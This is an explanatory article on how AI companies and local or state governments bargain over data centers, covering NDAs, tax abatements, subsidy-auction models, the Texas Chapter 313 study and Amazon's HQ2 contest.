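# Bargaining power between AI firms and the governments that host their data centers

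## Who negotiates over an AI data center, and what each side brings

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that store and process information for people elsewhere. The spread of artificial intelligence has pushed companies to build very large ones. The Graham Sustainability Institute's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) defines a "hyperscale" center as one that houses more than 5,000 servers and can cover millions of square feet. A company that wants to build one needs land where local rules allow it, a lot of electricity and often water, and it usually asks for lower taxes. Public bodies control most of these things, so the company has to bargain for them.

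The host government is the public body that can grant or withhold what a project needs. It may be a town, a county, a state, a public utility, or sometimes a nation. It negotiates with the AI firm, a term that covers both the technology company that will use the building and the developer that builds it. Bargaining power is the ability to win a larger share of the value the deal creates.

This bargaining is common in the United States, which has about 580 hyperscale data centers and another 437 on the way, according to a 2026 Synergy Research Group count cited by Public Sector Consultants (2026). Resistance has also grown quickly. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 moratoria (temporary halts on new applications) and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026.

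### The parties

The end user is the company that will run its computing in the building. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 whose deal reporters have documented unusually well, that is Meta. Often the end user does not sign with the host. In Saline Township, Michigan, the applicant was Related Digital, a developer, meaning a company that assembles land, money and permits, builds the data center and leases it out. Related Digital told the township that its tenant was a large American public company and named six firms as examples of that size, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Oracle's part in the project has since become public. Some developers apply before they have a tenant, according to the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for opponents of data centers, and the host may then be unable to find out how much power or water the building will use.

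Either of them may act through a shell company, a legal entity with little or no business of its own, whose name goes on the documents in place of the real party's. Meta used two in Beaver Dam, Balloonist LLC and Degas LLC. A landowner who knows that the buyer is a trillion-dollar company will ask for more, and the Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), written for the industry, acknowledges that anonymity can secure better deals on land and subsidies. Reporters can sometimes identify the company behind the shell. Hunterbrook linked a company proposing a data center in Mount Orab, Ohio, to Meta partly because it had the same incorporation date as Balloonist.

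Larger firms may also hire a site-selection consultant to search for locations and compare what each place offers. For *Mediating Local Economic Development*, Wood and Phelps (2020) interviewed local development organizations and concluded that these consultants make recruitment more efficient but raise hard questions about competition between places. Landowners also matter, and their interests usually align with the firm's. In Saline Township, landowners joined the developer in suing the township.

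The public side is more scattered. A city council or county board votes on zoning and local taxes. An economic development agency, which may be a state body or a nonprofit separate from the council, usually does the recruiting. The utility sells the power and has its own reasons to want the customer. Alliant Energy, which serves Beaver Dam, argued that Meta's demand would benefit other customers by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales, and the Meta site lies in Alliant's own commerce park. A state regulator approves the utility's terms of sale. Wisconsin's regulator has no say over the permitting or construction of data centers, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Ensures Stronger Public Transparency, Customer Protections* (2026), and Michigan's cannot control where companies build them. As a result, the firm or its consultant is often the only party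 that sees the whole deal.

### What each side can give

Zoning is the most basic thing a host can offer. If the local code treats a data center as an ordinary permitted use, the firm can build "by right", and staff approve any application that meets the rules. If the code requires a special-use or conditional permit, a board must hold a hearing and can attach conditions. A host can also annex land, build roads and sewers, supply water and move quickly. Speed is easy to undervalue. Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, a legal guide for developers, repeats the saying that time kills deals and gives an emergency moratorium in Oklahoma City as an example.

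Then there are taxes. Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives designed for data centers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*. The usual local tool is the tax abatement, an agreement to forgo all or part of a tax for a set number of years. Hosts increasingly ask for something back, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local governments, has a simple sum for judging the exchange. If an abatement saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, a community fund that the developer pays into should receive at least $900, or the host has lost money. (The sum leaves out interest, so late payments should be larger still.)

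A payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, is a negotiated payment that replaces some of the abated tax. Stillwater, Oklahoma, has such agreements for Google's campus. A clawback is a clause that makes the firm repay subsidies if it misses its promises. Some hosts reduce the need for one by withholding the money until the firm has met its commitments. For example, Beaver Dam agreed to issue up to $110 million in developer-funded bonds, mostly for private project costs, if the company builds the project and meets other terms.

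In return, Meta promised Beaver Dam an investment of more than $1 billion, over 1,000 construction workers at the peak and about 100 permanent jobs. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Meta to Invest $1 Billion on Beaver Dam Data Center* (2025), the mayor expects the company to make up 15 percent or more of the city's tax base, but only after the special tax district closes in 10 to 20 years. Meta (2025) also pledged $15 million to a fund that helps families with energy bills, and nearly $200 million for energy infrastructure. Most of that larger sum pays for things the data center itself needs, such as substations and transmission lines, so it mainly spares other customers those costs rather than giving them a benefit.

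The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which opposes these deals, tells communities to expect few permanent jobs and even fewer knock-on effects. Supporters largely agree about jobs and base their case on revenue. Some of that revenue does arrive. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, which has courted data centers for years, the 2025 budget update showed building-permit fees up 31 percent and electricity franchise fees up 48 percent.

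Some offers never reach a contract, and such informal promises are not always enforceable. Talburt, a county commissioner, told Spotlight PA (2026) that a contractor for Google had asked what the company could do to smooth things over and had offered extra money for schools or infrastructure in Osage County. Talburt declined. The company had earlier cut the county out of the tax agreement when the commissioners pushed back.

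### A deal from search to construction

Companies usually narrow a location search in three rounds, according to the UNC School of Government's *Perspectives on the Business Location and Site Selection Process*. They cut hundreds of communities to 10 or 15, then to three to five finalists, with whom they negotiate incentives. For a data center, the early screening depends largely on electricity. A campus may need 100 to 500 megawatts or more, and few places have that much to spare. Related Digital called the unused capacity on the transmission lines across its site in Saline "probably the most important and unique" thing about the site. Beaver Dam had been preparing for such a search, and by 2019 state and local officials had picked out its site for a major development.

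Confidential talks come next, typically under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), in which officials promise to keep facts about the project secret. The Beaver Dam Area Development Corp., the nonprofit that recruits business for the city, signed one with Balloonist on December 1, 2023. Wisconsin Watch found that the agreement barred the nonprofit from disclosing even that a project existed.

Around this time the firm buys land or an option on it, which is a paid right to buy later on agreed terms. Sellers may face the same secrecy. In *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), a farm owner named Grosser describes a visitor who would reveal a project's purpose, timeline and size only to someone who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and would not name the company even then. Grosser refused to sign, and local officials discussed the project publicly five months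 later.

In July 2024 the Beaver Dam city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with Degas. In November it created a tax incremental finance district, where growth in property tax goes toward development costs. The agendas and minutes of the two meetings do not mention a data center, though the November agreement does. In February 2025 the state's economic development agency signed a sales tax exemption with Degas. That month, 14 months after the NDA, the development corporation announced a "potential data center project" without naming the company.

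This is roughly where residents tend to come in. Miklian's review of the research says that they often, though not always, hear of a proposal after negotiations have begun, and the rezoning may already be over. In Menomonie, another Wisconsin city, the council changed its land-use ordinance in 2024 so that "warehousing" included data centers, more than a year before the city announced a $1.6 billion proposal. (The council reversed the definition in January 2026.)

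A public hearing normally precedes a rezoning or special permit, but it can involve little debate. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), the state-created board that negotiated a $3.6 billion campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, approved it with little discussion at a public meeting in April 2026, before a June town hall where residents shouted at officials.

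Meta identified itself as the company behind the Beaver Dam data center on November 12, 2025, when site work was already under way. The campus's power demand stayed hidden until the utility, Alliant, refiled its contract with the state regulator, which WisPolitics' *New details revealed for Meta's Beaver Dam data center* (2026) dates to late February 2026. The campus will demand up to 220 megawatts, six to eight times the peak demand of the whole city.

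Officials and companies have reasons for this order of events. Brad Davis of Meta said it would not be fair to take a community through the "highs and lows" of a site search in public. Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, pointed out that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would happen. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, would tell the public once staff have checked that a proposal is workable and it is ready for elected officials to consider. That rule seems reasonable, but Beaver Dam may not have met it, since the council voted on the predevelopment agreement seven months before the announcement. Delays can also happen without an NDA. DeForest, Wisconsin, signed none, and its staff still worked with a developer for seven months before the village announced anything.

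### Size, information and capacity

Critics of these deals often point only to the real contrast between a giant company and a small town, which combines three inequalities that work differently. Simple arithmetic helps to separate them.

Suppose a campus would create 100 units of value at one site. The firm could get 60 from its next-best site, and the host would get 10 from leaving the land as it is. These amounts, which each party gets if the deal fails, are their outside options. Agreement adds 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If the two sides split that gain evenly, the firm gets 75 and the host gets 25. If the firm's next-best site were worth 80, the gain would shrink to 10 and the host would get 15.

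The size of the parties does not directly determine their bargaining power, and a township with spare transmission lines may be in a stronger position than a city without them. Size can matter indirectly, because a rich firm can afford to hold several sites, to wait or to sue. Saline Township, with 2,277 people, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres in September 2025. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, and by mid-October the township had settled, letting the project go ahead in return for $14 million in funds for farmland, community investment and fire services. It is unclear from the settlement whether the township feared the legal bills or thought it would lose on the law. But small places do stop large projects, and Miklian counts hundreds that were stopped or relocated.

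The host does not know that the firm's alternative is worth 60. If the firm convinces the host that it is worth 80, the firm gets 10 extra units, although its real alternatives have not changed. The public in turn knows less than the officials negotiating the deal, and sometimes one part of the government knows less than another. In one New Mexico county, staff negotiated over a $165 billion data center under an NDA that kept information from elected officials.

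A capacity gap can remain even when both sides have the same facts, because one side has more staff, expertise, money or time to use them. For example, forecasting the assessed value of a data center and its fast-aging servers in year fifteen is specialist work, and a small town may have nobody who can do it.

The review of the power contract for Meta's Beaver Dam data center suggests that expertise can change a deal's terms. Alliant had asked the Public Service Commission to approve the contract unchanged. After commission staff and outside groups analyzed it, the commissioners in May 2026 strengthened the charge Meta would pay for leaving early and kept the power to adjust the cost-sharing later. But the commission could also legally reject the contract, which an expert adviser to the city could not have done, so the case doesn't show whether expertise or legal authority made the difference.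 The commission's influence was also limited by then, since the commissioners acknowledged that the campus would open in 2027 with or without a tailored contract (Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

Two questions need separate answers: whether a host with better information, or more staff to use it, would have obtained better terms, and whether the public can be said to have agreed to a deal that officials made on its behalf. A skilled agency could negotiate excellent terms that residents don't hear about until construction starts, and a fully informed town could vote for a bad deal. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDA for its $10 billion data center and put the executed contract, the land appraisals, and the water and power agreements on its website. Residents there know what the tax incentives are, though they still object to them.

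## What the threat to build elsewhere is worth

An exit threat is a firm's statement that it will build elsewhere unless terms improve. How much the firm can gain from the threat depends on its outside option, which the arithmetic in the previous section held fixed at 60. In practice, other hosts can raise the value of that option by offering the firm money too, so a county competes with every other place on the firm's shortlist.

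### Bidding for a firm as an auction

In *Subsidy Competition as an Auction* (2023), Cailin Slattery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats the contest between governments to attract a firm as an English auction, in which bidders keep raising their offers until only one is left. The bids are discretionary subsidies, which are tax breaks, grants or services that a government negotiates with one firm. The firm picks the place where its profit and the subsidy add up to the largest sum, which may not be the place offering the largest subsidy.

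The auction is a simplification, but it fits what officials describe. They make an offer, hear back from the firm and improve it. North Carolina's internal reports on one grant program describe the packages that rival states offered, because firms told the state when a rival's offer was better.

Each government stops bidding when the subsidy reaches the most it would pay for the firm, which Slattery calls its valuation. The runner-up therefore ends by offering its whole valuation, and the winner has to leave the firm only slightly better off than that:

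winning subsidy = runner-up's offer + (firm's profit at the runner-up's site − firm's profit at the winner's site)

Suppose a project is worth $100 million to county A and $80 million to county B, and the firm would earn $40 million in A and $50 million in B. If neither county can offer a subsidy, the firm builds in B. If both can, B will offer up to $80 million, which would give the firm $130 million. The firm earns $40 million in A without a subsidy, so A has to pay $90 million (strictly, a little more) to win, which leaves A with a gain of $10 million.

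Ten of the 90 that A pays makes up for A being the less profitable site, and A would have to pay it even if B offered nothing. The other 80 matches B's offer and is what the threat to go to B is worth to the firm once B joins the bidding, though B itself ends up with nothing.

Subsidies moved the project to the county that wanted it more, which raised the total value it creates from 130 to 140. But they cut the two counties' combined share of that value from 80 to 10.

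If A valued the project at only 85, B would keep it by paying 75, and the firm would collect 75 for building where it would have built anyway. If A valued it at 200, A would still pay 90, and the counties together would be better off than without subsidies. In every case, the winning county's gain equals the project's combined value to county and firm at its site, minus the combined value at the runner-up's site. So a county with a close substitute keeps very little, however large the project is.

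This is fairly favorable to the host, county A, which keeps the entire gain over the firm's next-best offer. The even split assumed in the previous section would leave it with 5. The rival's bid is what hurts county A, and a tougher negotiator there could do little about it.

### What the states paid and what they gained

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) estimates the model using about 400 American subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017, which Slattery collected by hand. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, or about $107,000 per promised job.

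Governments seldom publish losing bids, so Slattery worked from the winning subsidy and the identity of the runner-up. Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's own summary of the paper, explains the method with two imaginary car plants of the same size. South Carolina is the runner-up for both. Alabama wins one with $100 million and Ohio wins the other with $140 million. If the two winners differ only in Alabama's right-to-work law, which weakens unions, the law is worth $40 million to a carmaker. Many such comparisons put dollar values on other features of a place. For example, raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point costs a winning state about $11 million in extra subsidy for an average-sized manufacturer.

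Slattery then simulated a ban on discretionary subsidies and found that about half of the firms would have chosen other locations. Total welfare, defined as firms' profits plus governments' valuations, was 4.3 percent higher with competition than under the ban. States paid firms more than $40 billion, while the value they placed on the firms they won rose by only about $13 billion. Similarly, in the two-county example, the winner pays 90 for a gain of 20, because the project moves from a county that values it at 80 to one that values it at 100.

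The case for letting places compete is that subsidies can better match firms with the places that benefit most from them. A town with high unemployment may gain more from a factory than a prosperous city would, even though the firm would earn less there, and a subsidy lets the town attract it. In Slattery's data, places with higher unemployment did offer larger subsidies. If subsidies were banned, many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the firms they had attracted, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain more. This is one reason Slattery doubts that a truce among states would last. But the places that are struggling most rarely make a firm's shortlist, so they usually don't get to bid.

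Slattery's model favors competition by assuming that each state knows what a firm is worth to it, which rules out the winner's curse (the tendency of the most overoptimistic bidder to win). Slattery acknowledges in an earlier draft, *Bidding for Firms* (2022), that this makes competition efficient by construction. The 4.3 percent is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate. It fell to 1.2 percent when Slattery subtracted a conservative estimate of what firms spend on site consultants, and it soon disappears if states overrate firms even slightly. The valuations also measure only what officials will pay, and governors facing re-election pay more for the same factory. The finding that firms captured the gains is more reliable because the model does not build it in the same way.

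The model also assumes that the runner-up is a real alternative, which is not always true. South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a competing bid, though Nebraska was not a contender, according to BMW's internal documents.

### Texas school districts and firms with nowhere else to go

That episode comes from *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations* (2017), by Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He wanted to know how many firms would actually have left, and found a Texas tax program that came close to isolating the question.

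Chapter 313, a program Texas lawmakers created in 2001, limited the value on which a large project paid school property taxes. State law fixed the size of the benefit, so a $1 billion plant might pay tax on only $100 million whether it employed 50 people or 500. The state made up the school district's lost revenue. The firm still needed the district's approval, and the district could ask for a "supplemental payment", a share of the firm's tax savings, usually in cash.

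This left the two sides with only the size of the payment to negotiate. The district had no mandate to create jobs and bore no cost from the tax break, so it wanted the largest payment it could get. The firm's only leverage was the threat to build elsewhere. Firms also paid an application fee that let even the smallest district hire a professional consultant, and one Austin consulting firm worked on roughly two-thirds of the agreements. The quality of the districts' negotiators was therefore fairly constant, which is rare in this field. If Jensen was right, firms that could plausibly build elsewhere would pay much less than firms that could not.

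Across 257 projects from 2002 to 2014, districts got back an average of 31 percent of the tax savings, but one share in eight was below 10 percent and one in ten was above 48 percent. In 2007, when firms had signed 35 agreements, the leading consultant told a newspaper that only Toyota, Samsung, Texas Instruments and the refiner Motiva "really needed the incentives." Those four had paid districts between zero and 7 percent of their tax savings.

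Jensen also found firms whose bargaining position changed over time. The chemical company BASF gave a district 2 percent for its first project and 27 percent for an expansion seven years later. The investors in Sweetwater Power, a wind farm, paid 5 percent at first, then 44 and 62 percent when they extended it into neighboring districts. The size of the investment had little to do with what firms paid.

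To estimate how many projects the program had brought to Texas, Jensen asked five people who knew it well to review the list. They gave 106 verdicts, and in 82 of them they judged that the project would have come to Texas anyway. Jensen measured how closely the verdicts tracked the payments and applied that relationship to all 257 projects. Jensen estimated that about 15 percent of the firms would have gone to another state without the tax break, though most versions of the calculation gave a lower share. Jensen also estimated that Texas lost $4.4 billion in revenue on the firms that would have come anyway.

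The estimate rests on thin data. Many projects had only one expert's verdict, and another version of the estimate relies on the consultant's four names. Nearly half of the projects were wind farms, which are not typical. But Jensen also found signs in 29 of 86 early applications that the firm was very likely to invest in Texas regardless. Some firms had broken ground before the district approved the deal, and one wind company applied for a deal on turbines that had been running for three years. A cap on supplemental payments from 2009 also made later firms look more mobile than they were, so the 15 percent estimate is, if anything, too high.

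Jensen calls all this an "open secret". The districts had good advice and could see the turbines, but they approved the applications because the state bore the cost while they kept the payment. Knowing that a threat to build elsewhere is empty doesn't protect taxpayers if the body negotiating the deal is spending someone else's money.

Slattery's half and Jensen's 15 percent describe different firms. Slattery chose deals in which places had competed, while Jensen included every firm that used a program that rejected almost no one. Jensen's figure is closer to what other researchers find for incentives in general. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026), the W.E. Upjohn Institute, a research group in Michigan, estimated in 2018 that firms would have made the same choice without subsidies 75 to 98 percent of the time.

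### How easily an AI data center can go elsewhere

Neither study is about data centers. A host wants a car plant mainly for the jobs and gives up tax revenue to get them. It wants a data center mainly for the tax revenue, so if it bids with a tax abatement, it gives up what it hoped to gain. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's auditors, some local governments had cut their tax rates sharply to attract the industry, and the same $150 million of computer equipment would bring in anywhere from $0.4 million to $10.8 million in taxes over five years, depending on the county.

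Companies have threatened to build data centers elsewhere before. Justice and Shepherd (2025) recount in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a study for Georgia's state auditor, that Apple was expected to put a data center in North Carolina in 2009 until it indicated that it preferred Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. Virginia then passed its own exemption to look more competitive to the next company. Nobody outside Apple can say whether it would have chosen Virginia without the tax break.

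Justice and Shepherd mainly studied Georgia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Any project that meets the investment and job thresholds can have it, so a firm can get it without threatening to build elsewhere. Using records of data centers in all 50 states, and allowing for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers, they estimated that the exemption accounted for 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia and that the rest would have happened without it. Their university's 2022 study had assumed the exemption accounted for 90 percent, but it had no data on use of the exemption and took the figure from Virginia.

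The new estimate is better but still rough, because the researchers had to infer each data center's employment from its floor space. But company representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting Virginia's exemption expire would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep data centers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may be right. Industry sources in Georgia had said that a tax break may not "seal the deal" but its absence can "kill the deal", which is roughly what the auction model predicts when most rival states offer the same exemption. The exemptions cancel out, and each state has to keep paying for its own to remain competitive.

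Companies consider taxes late in a site search, though, and the early rounds rule out sites mainly over electricity. In Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), which surveyed more than 100 American executives and experts, developers, providers and operators named different obstacles for the present, but all three groups expected energy to be the greatest obstacle between now and 2030. Connecting to the grid now commonly takes two to four years in the main markets, according to the trade magazine Area Development.

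How much grid capacity limits a firm's options depends on where it wants to build. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the same new demand at each of six locations on the main Texas grid. The amount of electricity the grid failed to deliver differed by a factor of nearly a thousand between them. At Childress, adding half a gigawatt of demand left 496 gigawatt-hours unserved, about a ninth of what a steady load of that size uses in a year. But when the model allowed transmission lines to expand along with generation and storage, every location could take five gigawatts, the largest load tested. Gas plants built at the data centers achieved the same without new lines, at least in 2023 weather.

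A firm that can wait for new power lines, or bring its own power plant, can choose from many more places than one that needs the existing grid right away. Most firms are in a hurry. In Area Development's (2026) survey of site consultants across industries, 98.5 percent rated site readiness a top factor, up from 78 percent a year earlier, and 94 percent said the same of permit certainty. JLARC found that Mecklenburg County, Virginia, attracted Microsoft mainly because it had already identified a suitable site when the company came looking.

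In the auction, delay reduces the firm's profit at the slower site. Suppose county B can't connect the project for two years, and the wait cuts the firm's profit there from 50 to 20. B's best offer is now worth 100 to the firm instead of 130. County A can therefore win with 60 rather than 90 and keep 40 instead of 10, although nothing about A has changed. A's negotiators may not know that they can offer less.

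Training an AI model doesn't require a data center close to its users, so AI firms can consider remote places that wouldn't have suited earlier data centers. JLARC thinks this could give rural counties a chance at the industry, but it also weakens the host's position by giving firms more counties to play off against one another. Crowded grids weaken the host's position too. Area Development reports that congestion is sending developers to smaller markets where they can count on getting power.

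The other difficulty is that the scarce resource, spare electrical capacity, usually belongs to the utility rather than the county, and the utility may be just as willing to serve a campus across the county line. A firm with only a few regions to choose from may still have several neighboring counties along the same transmission line, each able to offer a lower tax rate. The county does control permission to build, which gives it considerable leverage when time is short. It has even more if it would be content to see the project leave, a case the auction doesn't cover because every bidder in it wants the prize.

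States are beginning to lower their bids. More than a dozen were curtailing or rewriting their data center tax exemptions by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Washington State has ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers. If rival states reduce their offers together, each can pay less, just as county A could have won for 10 if B had offered nothing.

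A state that repeals alone takes more of a risk, but Georgia's numbers suggest that it could still come out ahead on revenue. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) put the state tax forgone in fiscal 2025 at $474.2 million. If 70 percent of the projects had come anyway and paid in full, the state would have collected about $332 million. It would have lost about $42 million in other state taxes from the projects that stayed away, along with some 8,500 construction-related jobs and 1,600 connected with operations. (The auditors had first reported 28,350 construction-related jobs, but that figure included the projects that would have come anyway, and they corrected it in January 2026.)

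## What the firm knows and the host does not: Amazon's second headquarters

An information gap exists when one side knows facts that matter to the price or the decision and the other side does not. The two-county example left out such gaps. County A paid 90 because county B was offering 80, and the example assumed that A knew this. In practice, A would probably hear about B's offer from the firm, which gains nothing by passing on news that would lower the price.

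### Facts a host may lack

A host may lack the four facts that matter most. The first is how the firm really ranks its sites. Without it, the host can't tell how much the firm would lose by going elsewhere. The second is what rival hosts are offering, and whether they are still bidding. The third is what the project needs, which for a data center means mainly power, water and a completion date. A host that knew these needs could work out how few other places would do. The fourth is the project's taxable value in ten or fifteen years, which depends on how quickly the firm fills the building and replaces its servers. The firm has plans for both, while the host may have only a forecast that starts from the firm's own numbers.

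Suppose B withdraws its offer because its council votes against any subsidy, and only the firm knows. The firm could still earn $50 million in B, against $40 million in A, so A needs to pay only $10 million to win the project. If A still believes that B is offering $80 million, it will pay $90 million, and the firm will get an extra $80 million without lying.

The firm can also exaggerate what it would earn in B, but not by too much. If it claims 60 instead of 50, A would have to pay 100, which is all the project is worth to A. If it claims 70, A would drop out of the bidding. A firm that wants to exaggerate therefore needs to know the most that each host would pay.

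### The winner's curse

Counties A and B knew what the project was worth to them, as the states do in Slattery's auction model, but a real county has to estimate it. Suppose a project is worth 80 to any county, the firm would earn the same everywhere, and five counties estimate the project's worth at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The estimates are right on average, but if each county keeps bidding up to its own estimate, the bidding stops at 90, when the county with the second-highest estimate drops out. The county that guessed 100 wins and pays 90 for something worth 80, an example of the winner's curse.

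More bidders make the winner's overpayment worse, because one of them is more likely to badly overestimate the value. If only three counties had bid, with estimates of 70, 80 and 90, the bidding would have stopped at 80 and the winner would have broken even.

A careful bidder allows for this by stopping below its own estimate. In open bidding, it can also learn from when its rivals drop out. The county that guessed 100 would see others leave at 60, 70 and 80 and might begin to doubt its figure. If the offers are secret, it can't see where its rivals stop.

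### The call for bids

The best-known contest of this kind began on September 7, 2017, when Amazon invited places across North America to bid for a second headquarters, soon known as HQ2. Bidders had six weeks to respond. Amazon (2017) expected to hire as many as 50,000 people at an average of more than $100,000 a year and to invest over $5 billion.

Amazon gave bidders more detail about the project than many data center hosts ever get, including the company's name. It gave the floor space and cost of each early building phase, along with job and pay figures that it said were estimates and could change. It listed its preferences, among them a skilled workforce and an airport with direct flights, but said they were in no particular order and did not explain how it would rank the sites. But it called incentives "significant factors in the decision-making process", and asked each bidder to give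 the value of every incentive, the approvals required, how certain the incentive was and any clawback attached. It kept the right to choose several proposals or none.

Bidders used Amazon's figures to calculate their offers. After losing, the City of Dallas (2018) explained that it had set its $600 million package with an in-house model, using assumptions about Amazon's construction, hiring and salaries. Shared figures can make the winner's curse worse, because an optimistic forecast from the firm raises every bidder's estimate. If such a forecast added 10 to each of the five estimates above, the winner would lose 20.

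Amazon received 238 proposals and in January 2018 chose 20 finalists. It then had the finalists sign nondisclosure agreements and sent them a 29-page request for more information. Washington, D.C., Montgomery County in Maryland, and Northern Virginia were all finalists and competed with one another, although they are in the same metropolitan area and Amazon had asked each area for a single bid.

### What Amazon learned, and what the bidders learned

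New York's reply to the second request was 253 pages long, and the city posted it online by mistake. The New York Times' *High-Tech Degrees and the Price of an Avocado* describes the contents, which include degrees by university, the zoning of dozens of parcels and the price of an avocado at Whole Foods, a chain Amazon owns. Most of this was public but scattered across many sources. Joseph Parilla, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said some of the data on education existed only inside organizations.

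*Amazon's treasure trove of data* (Axios, 2018) reports that other bidders revealed plans for train stations and shopping complexes that their own residents had not seen. Parilla told Axios that Amazon was also looking for sites for its next data center and logistics center.

An Amazon spokesman, Adam Sedo, answered that most of the information was public and that development offices routinely give it to companies. As an example of how Amazon had used it, he said the company had learned of a New Orleans program that lets companies help shape community college classes, and had begun to consider the city for a robotic warehouse. Such knowledge could benefit both sides, because it can lead a firm to a place it would have overlooked. Knowing what a place is willing to pay, however, only helps the firm get more of the gain. Amazon now had that information for much of the continent, although an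 opening offer may be well below the most a place would pay.

The bidders learned much less about one another. Olumhense reported in the Chicago Tribune that Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks corporate subsidies, argued that the NDAs stopped officials in different places from sharing information to avoid overspending. Two finalists under NDAs, for example, might not have been free to tell each other whether they were still bidding.

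Bidders did hear about the largest offers. By August 2018 the public knew of bids worth $7 billion to $8.5 billion (Laursen 2018, *What Incentives Has Your City Offered Amazon In Its HQ2 Bid?*). New Jersey and Maryland had passed special legislation for their bids, which is hard to do in secret. So finalists mostly saw the most expensive competing offers, which would tend to push the other offers up.

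### Bids that residents could not read

Chambers of commerce, which are private business associations, and other development groups wrote many of the bids for local governments. In Detroit, a committee headed by the billionaire Dan Gilbert submitted the bid, and one of his companies owned most of the land Amazon would have bought, according to Brookings' *Five economic development takeaways from the Amazon HQ2 bids*, which reviewed 26 public bids. None of the 26 included a letter of support from an environmental group.

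Using a private body also shielded the bids from public records laws. In 2013, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state's law did not cover private groups that perform specific services for government, such as chambers of commerce. MuckRock's *Why haven’t a majority of Amazon HQ2 finalists released their proposals?* (2018) found that five finalist cities (Atlanta, Austin, Denver, Indianapolis and Los Angeles) turned down records requests, saying that another body was handling the bid. Council members in Austin and Indianapolis told reporters that many city leaders did not know what their cities had offered.

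Good Jobs First (2018) pointed out that most finalists were hiding their first-round bids, although Amazon had not required secrecy in that round. Some cities blamed their NDAs with Amazon, but those came after the first round. Boston and Toronto published their first-round bids immediately, and both became finalists.

Weeks after Amazon announced the winners, MuckRock's *#AmazonHQ2 and transparency* found only 82 of the 238 proposals. Twenty-five places had posted theirs without being asked. Nineteen of the released documents had passages blacked out, most often about sites and tax incentives, and seven finalists had released nothing.

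### The offers that lost and the offers that won

In November 2018 Amazon split the project between Long Island City in Queens, New York, and Arlington, Virginia, with 25,000 jobs for each. Neither had made the largest offer. Newark, New Jersey, had offered $7 billion and Montgomery County, Maryland, $8.5 billion, though The Wall Street Journal's *New York Dangled Extra Incentives in Initial Bid to Lure Amazon HQ2* gives Maryland's offer as $5 billion. Another bid offered more than $20 billion in tax breaks over 99 years.

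The terms below come from Amazon's announcement (2018), except for the city programs and the higher figure for New York's building grant, which Governor Andrew Cuomo's office gave to Route Fifty (*Amazon Officially Names 'HQ2' Sites in NYC and Virginia*, 2018).

| | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per job | Tax credits of up to $1.2 billion ($48,000 a job) | Cash grants of up to $550 million ($22,000 a job) |
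| Other direct incentives | Building grant of $325 million (Cuomo's office: $505 million) | $23 million from growth in Arlington's hotel tax |
| Programs open to any firm | City tax breaks of about $1.3 billion through 2038 | None listed |
| Public works | Part of Amazon's property tax payments (a PILOT) set aside for local infrastructure | $195 million for transport, about $28 million for local infrastructure and open space |
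| Forecast of extra tax revenue over 20 years | More than $10 billion | $3.2 billion |

Excluding the city programs, New York agreed to pay about $61,000 per job and Virginia about $23,000. Taxes may explain part of the difference, since the Brookings review found that many of the highest-tax states made some of the largest offers.

New York's deal also looks different depending on the forecast of tax revenue. The full package of about $3 billion is close to 30 percent of the $10 billion forecast in the announcement, but about 11 percent of the projection Cuomo preferred, which was up to $27.5 billion over 25 years. The forecasts cover different periods and may assume different numbers of jobs, and residents had no easy way to tell which was more reliable.

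The state's first bid, in October 2017, offered up to $2.5 billion, $800 million more than the final figure. State officials told the Journal that the first offer was higher because the original project was larger, and that they had refined the package during the talks. But if the first offer was for all 50,000 jobs, it came to $50,000 a job, less than the final deal cost per job.

### New York and Virginia after the announcement

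Amazon withdrew from the New York deal on February 14, 2019, after three months. In a statement carried by ABC7 Chicago's *Amazon cancels plans to build headquarters in Long Island City, New York*, the company said that 70 percent of New Yorkers supported the project in polls but that a number of state and local politicians would not work with it. Several City Council members had opposed the deal, although the council had no authority over it, according to Gothamist's *Amazon Cancels Plan To Open NYC Campus In Queens* (2019).

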